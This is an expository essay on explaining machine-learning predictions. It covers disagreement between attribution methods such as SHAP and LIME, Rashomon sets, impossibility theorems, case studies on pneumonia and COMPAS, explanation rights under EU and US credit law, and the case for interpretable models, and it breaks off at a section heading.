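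This builds on model class reliance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as the range of a variable's importance across all models of a given kind whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. For the lender who records every income twice, the permutation importance of the tax figure ranges from 0 to 2/3 among models that average the two figures, depending on the weight they give it. The range shows that a good model can use the tax figure but doesn't have to, which a score from one model can't show.

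Among employed applicants in the loan example, by contrast, income alone is the only linear formula in income and savings that makes no errors. If the margin is zero, each variable's range shrinks to a single value, 2/3 for income and 0 for savings. Tohidian and colleagues prove that their method detects suitable neighbourhoods reliably as the amount of data grows, and report that it found local patterns in simulated and real data that global methods missed. But each neighbourhood belongs to one case, so a loan officer has no fixed list of groups to learn, and each new applicant may need a new description.

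## Why explanations of the same model disagree

Applicant A's savings have a slope of 0, a SHAP value of 0.15 and a pure effect of 0.3. All three numbers are correct, because each follows exactly from the loan model's rule. An analyst who gets three such answers from a trained model has no rule to check them against. The answers may differ because the methods answer different questions, the estimates are noisy, the explanations come from different models that predict about equally well, or an explanation is wrong about the model.

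| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Make both methods remove variables and count interactions in the same way | The gap survives any number of random draws but closes once the settings match |
| Noisy estimates | Repeat each method on the same model and case, then increase the number of draws | Scores change between runs, and the gap shrinks with more draws |
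| Several good models | Refit the model and explain the same cases with the same method | Accuracy hardly changes but the scores do |
| Error about the model | Work out what the explanation implies for a new input, and run the model on it | The model's output doesn't match |

Analysts should rule out noise first, because comparing scores that still change from run to run shows very little. Differences between good models can't explain why two explanations of a single fitted model disagree, but few analysts work with only one model. LOCO refits the model for every variable, lenders retrain on new data, and two teams with the same data often end up with different models.

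An explanation can seem wrong when it answers a different question, so judging it requires knowing what it claims. The SHAP value of 0.15 for A's savings, for instance, is wrong only if it is read as a claim that more savings would raise A's score. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction, calling an explanation misleading if the prediction is wrong or the method fails at what its designers intended, and incompatible with another if both methods work but contradict each other. The paper also points out that an explanation may change sharply between similar cases because the model does. In the loan example, two applicants who differ only in employment type have different gradients, both correct.

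### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They looked instead at which variables came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

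- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ variables that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared variables that hold the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared variables that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of variables, using Spearman's coefficient.
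- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order.

The SHAP and full-effect explanations for applicant A are both exactly right, but their agreement scores are low. SHAP ranks the variables as income, savings, employment type, while the full effect ranks them as income, employment type, savings. With $k = 2$, the first four measures are all 1/2. The rank correlation is also 1/2, and the pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

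Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. One data set described 4,937 defendants with seven variables. The models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, rated each one as high or low risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Methods disagreed more on German credit data with 20 variables, and still more on news articles, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.

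Some of these numbers depend heavily on the measure. COMPAS has seven variables, and any two sets of five share at least three, so feature agreement on the top five can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be low even for nearly identical lists. If two methods each list their top eleven words, and the second list puts a new word first and moves the others down one place, the lists share ten words but have a rank agreement of zero.

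Noise is an unlikely cause of the COMPAS results. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of random draws until the scores stopped changing, and for Kernel SHAP they used all 128 subsets of the seven variables. The pattern of agreement suggests that the methods measure different quantities. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes, and the gradient times the input agreed with integrated gradients, which also measures amounts, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Rankings by slope and by amount can differ even in a logistic regression, where slopes rank the variables by their coefficients and amounts measured from a baseline of zero rank them by coefficient times value.

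Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement between methods for the neural network compared with logistic regression. They suggest that methods may produce different false explanations as models become more complex. Their results can't establish this, because stronger interactions between variables would also make correct methods disagree. Herbinger and colleagues, who designed GRANITE, define disagreement as coming only from how methods remove variables and count interactions, which excludes noise and error.

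In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were based on intuition about the variables, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because a correct explanation of a flawed model should look wrong.

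Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, therefore describes 12 people. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is, but it is still worrying that only two people mentioned testing the explanations.

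### When equally good models use different variables

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, expresses permutation importance as a ratio instead of a difference and calls it the model's reliance on variable $j$:

$$\mathrm{MR}_j(F) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}), Y)]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X), Y)]}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the variable doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the near-best models. These models are called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about four witnesses who describe the same event differently.

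Suppose the lender's two income figures, from the tax return and the payslip, no longer match exactly. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Repayment is the average of the two figures plus independent noise with variance 0.16. A model that weights the tax figure by $w$ and the payslip figure by $1-w$ has a squared error of $0.16 + 0.2(w-0.5)^2$, so every $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps the error within 5% of its minimum.

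| Weight on tax figure | Error | Error after shuffling tax figure | Reliance on tax figure | Reliance on payslip figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.36 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.66 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 1.12 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

For this class of models, the tax figure has a range of 2.1 to 6.7. Every near-best model uses it, but the two figures have opposite orders of importance in the models in the first and last rows, which have the same error. The range also depends on how much extra error a model can have and still count as near-best. A model that doesn't use the tax figure has an error of 0.21, 31% above the best. A lender willing to accept that much error could do without the tax figure, and the range would start at 1.

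Fisher and colleagues used such ranges to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They fitted flexible models to predict its scores and calculated how much any good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion requires at least one good imitation in their class of models to rely on these variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can confirm from the scores alone. They left open how to calculate these ranges for neural networks.

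Later researchers have collected large numbers of near-best models instead of searching for the two extremes. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots each variable's range over a pool of 1,000 sparse logistic regressions, along with how often the models select it. A range from a saved pool may be too narrow, because the pool can miss the most extreme models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from the single best tree with rankings from 10,000 near-best trees. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on the "bank" data set. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these values to 0.89 and 0.64, so even a modest number of models can be much more informative than one.

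*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each good model, be the same for all of them, and order every pair of variables. In the example of the two income figures, the model with a weight of 0.3 relies more on the payslip figure and the one with a weight of 0.7 relies more on the tax figure, so any ranking that puts one figure above the other is wrong for one of the models.

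*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) provides a more realistic case from genetics. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes, one for each combination of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps coefficients small). Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions when regularisation was strong and in none when it was weak. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions when regularisation was strong and in 87 when it was weak.

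Bensmail's "regions" are groups of fitted models with similar explanations, not parts of the input space. LIME scores always produced two groups, but SHAP values produced between two and six, because the explanations change gradually as the penalty changes. This change also appears in SHAP values that involve no random draws, so noise can't explain it. Calling the models' accuracy "the same" is a little generous, because the strongly regularised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, and the 0.21-point difference is about an eighth of the average error rate.

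Researchers in genomics often deal with such variation by averaging explanations over many models. Bensmail simulated this by averaging over a range of penalties and reporting the top 50 genes. The list shared 41 genes with the closest fitted model, but which model was closest depended mainly on where the simulated researcher had centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports. Bensmail also reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. No refitted model had more than 23 of the 50 averaged genes among its own top 50, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 models.

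In that reconstruction, each model's explanation used a different set of patients, which could also have caused the disagreement. To separate the two causes, Bensmail compared one model's explanations on two groups of patients, two models' explanations on the same patients, and two models' explanations on different patients, using equal numbers of patients throughout. The two models' explanations still disagreed on the same patients, so the models themselves differed.

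Bensmail cites a more cautious method by Laberge and colleagues, which keeps a statement about importance only if it holds for every model within a set tolerance. It would correctly leave the lender's two income figures unranked, though a complete ranking would be more convenient.

### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

Using one model, with no noise, does not ensure that an explanation answers the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, consider how a model behaves when one variable changes near a given case. An applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the score, or an auditor whether a small change in some variable affects it at all. Their theorem has four premises:

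1. The attribution method is complete, so its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of comparison cases.
2. The method is linear. If a model adds up separate functions of single variables, each variable gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
3. Some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it.

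Now take any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. The theorem implies that any rule for deciding between them from the attributions alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of deciding correctly across models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the lowest across models of the second kind. Deciding by coin toss already achieves equality.

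Suppose only income affects the score, income is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and an applicant has an income of 0.25. By completeness, income's attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the average score.

| Score | Applicant's score | Average score | Attribution | Slope at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/2 minus the absolute value of income | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
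| Income if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The first two models give the same attribution, although a small rise in income would help the applicant under one and hurt them under the other. The third gives an attribution of zero, although income matters there just as much as in the first. The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour near the applicant, then changes the function elsewhere to give the average, and therefore the attribution, any desired value. Linearity extends the argument to models with more variables.

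Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal removal both satisfy the first two premises. Conditional Shapley values don't satisfy the second when variables are correlated, because they can give credit to a variable that the model doesn't use but that copies one it does. When variables are independent, conditional Shapley values equal the marginal ones, so they still fail in the same way.

The strongest objection is to the fourth premise, because training may never produce the awkward models the proof needs. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about a typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that in a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and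 three image data sets, explained 20 test cases per network, and compared the explanations with the outputs for slightly altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The tests of whether to raise or lower a variable show that a common way of reading attributions is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information. In the tests, an attribution above the same cutoff in every case counted as a sign that raising the variable would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point to published work that uses attributions in much the same way. The rule fails even for a lender who scores everyone by the mean of income and savings. An applicant with an income of −0.4 gets a SHAP value of −0.2 for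 income, yet a higher income would raise the score. Dividing −0.2 by −0.4 would recover the slope of 1/2, but the tests didn't use the variable's value. The theorem avoids this problem because it allows a different rule for each case.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods reveal exactly, or to sufficiently small changes, which gradients describe correctly. The most general way around it is to run the model on many altered inputs, as an ICE curve does. If there is a limit to how steep the model can be, the chance of missing an effect of a given size shrinks geometrically with the number of runs. This takes more computation when variables change together. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs to detect an effect of ten pixels with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The theorem also does not address how far a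 prediction lies from the average or how to divide that distance among the variables.

### Tests of faithfulness

A deletion test replaces the variables that an explanation ranks highest, for example with their average values, and measures how far the prediction moves. Such a test creates inputs that can't occur, and it favours explanations that remove variables the same way it does. Setting A's savings to the average of 0 leaves the score at 0.8, so the test penalises an explanation that reports the pure effect of 0.3, even though 0.3 is the exact value of a different quantity.

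Remove and Retrain, a test by Sara Hooker and colleagues, deletes the top-ranked variables from the data and trains a new model. The new model is trained on the altered data, so such inputs aren't unfamiliar to it, but it may use other variables as substitutes for the deleted ones. When the lender's two income figures match exactly, deleting the one the model uses and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, so an explanation that correctly ranks that figure first fails the test. Krishna and colleagues add that analysts often can't retrain the model because they have no access to it.

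In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a neural network's learned weights with random ones and computing the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. A change doesn't show that the method is good, since scores picked at random would also change. SHAP values and pure effects would both normally change, so the test doesn't help an analyst choose between them.

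Tests with synthetic truth generate data from a known formula and check whether an explanation recovers it. The trained model may have learned something else, such as a near-copy of the intended variable, and then a correct explanation of the model fails the test. Writing the formula directly into the model avoids this problem, as in the loan example. But someone still has to decide which scores count as correct, and that choice favoured R-LOCO in its own synthetic tests. Success on a short formula also doesn't show that a method works on a large model whose true behaviour nobody knows.

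Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, and they treat methods defined by an explicit formula, such as gradients, as faithful by design. Faithfulness in this sense only means that the numbers follow from the formula. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know and then testing that, which is a stricter and more useful standard. For A, this means checking whether lower savings would change the score, not whether 0.15 is the correct Shapley value.

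### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between two methods is good evidence that both are right only if they would probably have disagreed had one been wrong. Many explanation methods are too similar to meet this condition. Krishna and colleagues found that, on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared an average of 95% of their top-ranked patches. Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with different weights, so unrealistic images could distort both explanations in the same way. In the one-variable models above, every complete method gives the same attribution, but that attribution doesn't show whether a higher income would help.

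Agreement can still help rule out particular errors. If two independently written programs compute the same SHAP values, a coding mistake is less likely. If repeated runs agree, noise is probably small. If pure and full effects are equal for every case, interactions can't be distorting either, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how to divide interactions among the variables.

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between explanation methods to the training objective, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. The resulting agreement may be genuine, for instance if training produces a model with weaker interactions, but it is no longer an independent check on the methods. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

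*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicts between explanations as places to investigate. Its tool displays TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME scores for a random forest beside rules taken from the forest's trees, and users judge by eye where these agree. This is a sensible use of disagreement, but users shouldn't decide which scores to trust by counting how many methods agree. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both compute Shapley values, so they don't count as two independent methods when they agree with each other but not with LIME.

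## What each kind of explanation lets people check

A developer or regulator wants to know which variables a model relies on overall. An auditor may ask whether it treats one group differently from another, and a person it has scored usually wants to know why the decision went against them.

Suppose the lender in the loan example approves every score of 0.5 or more. Applicant B is employed, with an income of 0.3 and savings of 0.9. B therefore scores 0.3, and the lender refuses the loan.

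A developer deciding which data feeds to protect needs a global measure that fully counts interactions, such as permutation importance, which gives all three variables the same value. If the developer looked only at B, whose savings don't affect the score, the lender might stop checking its savings data and make the scores of the self-employed unreliable.

To check whether the model treats the self-employed differently, an auditor needs a separate curve for each group and the groups' average scores. The global curve for employment type is flat, so an auditor who saw only that curve could wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups equally.

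B needs the local answer, that the lender counted only B's income, which was too low. The global answer, that income and savings matter equally, is true of the model, but it might lead B to save more, which would not help.

An explanation at the wrong scope can still help people spot a possible problem. LIME's explanation of a single newsgroup message showed that the classifier relied on message headers, but finding out how much this mattered required counting the headers in all the training messages.

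### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.) The project still decided not to use the neural networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

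The project team found the asthma pattern because a less accurate system produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked its doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real because such patients received prompt and often intensive care.

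The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping the variable. They worried more about similar errors that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient.

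Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets with a more flexible model that people can still read:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of variables. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and the model used only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. It again learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, which the original project had missed and which may have the same cause. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape that led to another discovery. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

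Only some relevance measures would have exposed the asthma pattern in a neural network. Permutation importance could show that the network used asthma, which no doctor would find strange. A PD curve would have raised questions by showing that predicted risk falls when asthma changes from absent to present. The SHAP value for asthma would probably be negative for an asthmatic patient too, but only someone who looked at such a patient's SHAP values would see it. No measure could have shown that intensive care caused the pattern, because the cause wasn't in the model. Accuracy on test patients couldn't reveal the problem either, since those patients had received the same care.

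Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Without the term, the model gives asthmatic patients the same score as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthmatics face a higher risk without special care. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of that risk, which the data can't provide. Either change would probably make the model less accurate on the test patients, because the asthmatics among them did have a lower risk. Whether the model needs changing depends on its use. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original is a good model for a health insurer, but not for deciding how to treat patients.

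### A recidivism model in four regions

COMPAS is harder to audit because its formula is secret. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to imitate it, using records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. They kept the records of 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants, each rated high or low for the risk of violent reoffending. The model predicted this rating from age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, ethnicity and gender. The researchers call ethnicity and gender "inadmissible" because a risk score should not depend on them.

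On average, the predicted risk fell with age and rose steeply with the number of prior crimes up to about ten. It was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men. A regulator who saw only these averages might conclude that ethnicity and gender made little difference to anyone's predicted risk.

However, the ICE curves varied widely, and the interaction test PINT flagged all five variables as interacting. GADGET, which searches for regions where such curves are similar, split the defendants at an age of about 32 and then split each group by the number of prior crimes. This split into four regions removed 86% of the spread among the curves.

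| Region | Predicted risk | Gaps by ethnicity and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, few prior crimes | High at about 20, then falls quickly with age | Larger |
| Younger, many prior crimes | High, falls slowly with age | Small |
| Older, few prior crimes | Low | Small |
| Older, many prior crimes | Falls slowly with age | Larger |

The global curves had averaged the larger gaps with the small ones. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that makes its predictions more severe for some defendants.

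A simpler explanation for the pattern might be that a predicted risk near 0 or 1 has little room to move. Suppose belonging to one ethnic group adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a high rating for every defendant. A probability of 5% then becomes 8%, but a probability of 50% becomes 62%. The gap would be largest where age and criminal record point in opposite directions, as they do in the two regions with larger gaps. The gaps would still be harmful, since a shift of 12 percentage points is most likely to change the rating of a defendant whose predicted risk is in the middle.

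The audit can't show that COMPAS itself uses ethnicity, and Herbinger and colleagues say their results don't support conclusions about the commercial model. If COMPAS uses information correlated with ethnicity that is missing from the five inputs, an imitation may use ethnicity as a substitute for it. The plotted bands show how much defendants vary within a region, not how uncertain the gaps are. The audit is most useful to an investigator with access to COMPAS, who can use it to decide which defendants to examine first. It is compatible with Fisher and colleagues' conclusion that race and sex are probably not the dominant factors in the score, because a variable can matter little overall and still matter in some groups.

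### What a refused applicant could change

A defendant can't change their age or past convictions, but a refused borrower may want advice on what to do before applying again. SHAP values are a poor guide to that. The table compares B with three groups of applicants.

| | Income | Savings | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, compared with everyone | 0.225 | 0.225 | −0.15 |
| SHAP values, compared with the employed | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
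| SHAP values, compared with employed applicants who just passed | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single change that leads to approval | Rise of 0.2 | None | Switch to self-employment |

When B is compared with all applicants, B's income and savings have the same positive value. But a modest rise in income would lead to approval, while no increase in savings would help as long as B is employed. The positive value for income means only that B earns more than the average applicant, which wasn't enough for approval.

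The comparison with employed applicants who just passed is more helpful, because all of them have an income of 0.5. SHAP values are in units of the score, so the value of −0.2 matches the missing income only because the score rises one for one with income among the employed. If the score were half of income and the lender lowered its threshold to 0.25, the SHAP value would be −0.1, but B would still need 0.2 more income.

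To find out what B could change, the lender has to run the model on altered applications. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose looking for the closest input that would have led to a different decision. For a loan with threshold $t$, this means solving

$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \ge t,$$

where $x$ is the actual application, $x'$ is an altered one and $D$ measures the size of the change. The answer depends on how $D$ compares a rise in income with a change of employment. B probably knows better than the lender which would be easier, so the lender should offer both.

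Even a correct answer about the model can be bad advice. The model would approve B as a self-employed applicant because it would then count B's savings of 0.9. But if starting a business used up more than 0.4 of those savings, the model would reject B again. Good advice requires knowing how one change affects the other inputs. The advice may also fail if the lender retrains the model before B reapplies, because a new model that is just as accurate may have a different rule.

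### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people who are subject to fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

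The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must still show the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the person may see.

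The judgment doesn't discuss attributions, but a bare list of them would probably be a weak answer. SHAP values comparing B with everyone would give income and savings equal credit, which is hardly more informative than the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet described. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to data the model doesn't use, although the company has to tell people which of their data it used. It would be much clearer to tell B that an income of 0.5 would have been enough and that savings made no difference. B could then contest the decision if the lender had recorded the wrong income.

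Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system, not from its developer. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A list of attributions covers only the model's output. If a loan officer saw B's score and then decided, the lender would also have to explain how much the score counted and what else the officer considered.

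When people can start using this right is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the Act's duties, but Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules that classify systems as high-risk in areas such as employment and essential services. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the systems with this later date. If a refused borrower relied on Article 86 before then, the lender might object that no rule in force yet classified its system as high-risk.

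In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender uses a scoring system, the rule's official commentary accepts as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who just passed. On a scorecard that adds up points, the differences from the average of all applicants equal the SHAP values.

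Attributions therefore fit the American duty better than the European ones, but the choice of comparison group can change the stated reason. Employment type is the only factor that counts against B when B is compared with everyone, but income is the only one when B is compared with employed applicants who narrowly passed. Both reasons are defensible, since a change in either would have led to approval. The commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so a notice that lists only "income" can satisfy the rule without telling B how much more income B needed.

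### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should stop relying on explanations of unreadable models when the stakes are high, because these explanations can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a complete model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that doesn't match everywhere is wrong about some cases, and users may not know which.

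This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the whole model, but not against narrower claims. It is exactly true that B would have passed with an income of 0.5, although this applies only to B. Narrower claims still have limits. In the pneumonia project, the team could have received correct answers about asthma and still not known what else to ask.

Rudin's next premise is that hidden errors are especially harmful when decisions affect people's freedom or health. COMPAS can use the answers to a long questionnaire, and one mistyped answer can change a score without the defendant or the judge noticing. With a short published rule, a defendant could redo the calculation and catch errors in the inputs or arithmetic. A readable rule can still be unfair or contain a pattern like the one for asthma, but critics can see what they are objecting to.

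The argument also depends on the premise that readable models are usually about as accurate as black-box models, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. Rudin's example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest within two years from age, sex and number of past offences, about as accurately as COMPAS. More generally, she argues that when many different models fit a data set almost equally well, at least one of them may be simple.

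These premises lead her to propose that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it only requires somebody to measure the gap in accuracy, so it holds even if the premise about accuracy fails for a particular task.

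The evidence suggests that the accuracy gap between readable and less readable models is often small for tabular data. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.858 for their readable model, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for a boosted model. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable and boosted models had nearly the same AUC, about 0.783. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used alternatives on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

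These results come from tables of named variables and are weak evidence about images or text, where a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself. They also depend on the choice of readable model. Breiman's single trees were far less accurate than a forest at classifying letters, and additive models can't capture interactions among three or more variables unless someone adds terms for them.

Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission model started from 3,956 variables and had more than 4,000 terms, too many for any doctor to study, so Caruana and colleagues sorted each patient's terms by how much they added to the predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted readmission probability of 93%, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. Each contribution is exact, but the paper displays only six terms, and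 the contributions don't show whether changing the treatment would help. To rank terms across the whole model, the researchers suggest using the loss in AUC when a term is removed, the term's accuracy on its own, or its largest contribution for any patient. They consider none of these measures correct by itself and recommend combining them, so users of a readable model this large must still choose how to measure importance.

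## Whether relevance scores help people rely on the right predictions

Readable models and relevance measures are supposed to improve decisions by showing people which variables a prediction depends on. Researchers have tested this on data scientists, students and thousands of online workers, with mixed results.

Many studies measure trust, the feeling that a model is reliable, usually with a questionnaire. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A loan officer who comes to trust a model more may follow more of its mistakes. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. This correlation is little evidence of whether users trusted the systems at the right times.

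In a task with two possible answers, suppose that a model is right with probability $p$, and that a person follows its right predictions with probability $a$ and its wrong ones with probability $b$. The person's accuracy is then

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b).$$

With perfectly appropriate reliance, the person follows every right prediction ($a = 1$) and no wrong ones ($b = 0$). If an explanation makes the person follow right and wrong predictions more often by the same amount $\delta$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\delta$. With a model that is right 84% of the time, following it 10 percentage points more often adds 6.8 points of accuracy, although the person has become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Researchers therefore need to measure $a$ and $b$ separately, or check whether the person and the model together are more accurate than the model alone. They are more accurate together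 only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones.

### The argument from explanation to reliance

The usual argument that relevance scores lead to appropriate reliance has four premises:

1. The scores are faithful to the model.
2. The reader understands them.
3. Understanding them reveals when the model is wrong.
4. The reader acts on this, following right predictions and overriding wrong ones.

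Faithfulness depends on the method and the question. The other premises are about people, and only experiments with people can test them. Before recruiting anyone for the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran tests with simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the variables as untrustworthy and assumed that every simulated user would recognise and discount them. The simulated users then identified the trustworthy predictions better with LIME than with three alternatives. This is evidence that LIME finds the variables a model uses, but the simulation assumed that users would understand the scores and respond correctly.

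### Whether people understand the scores

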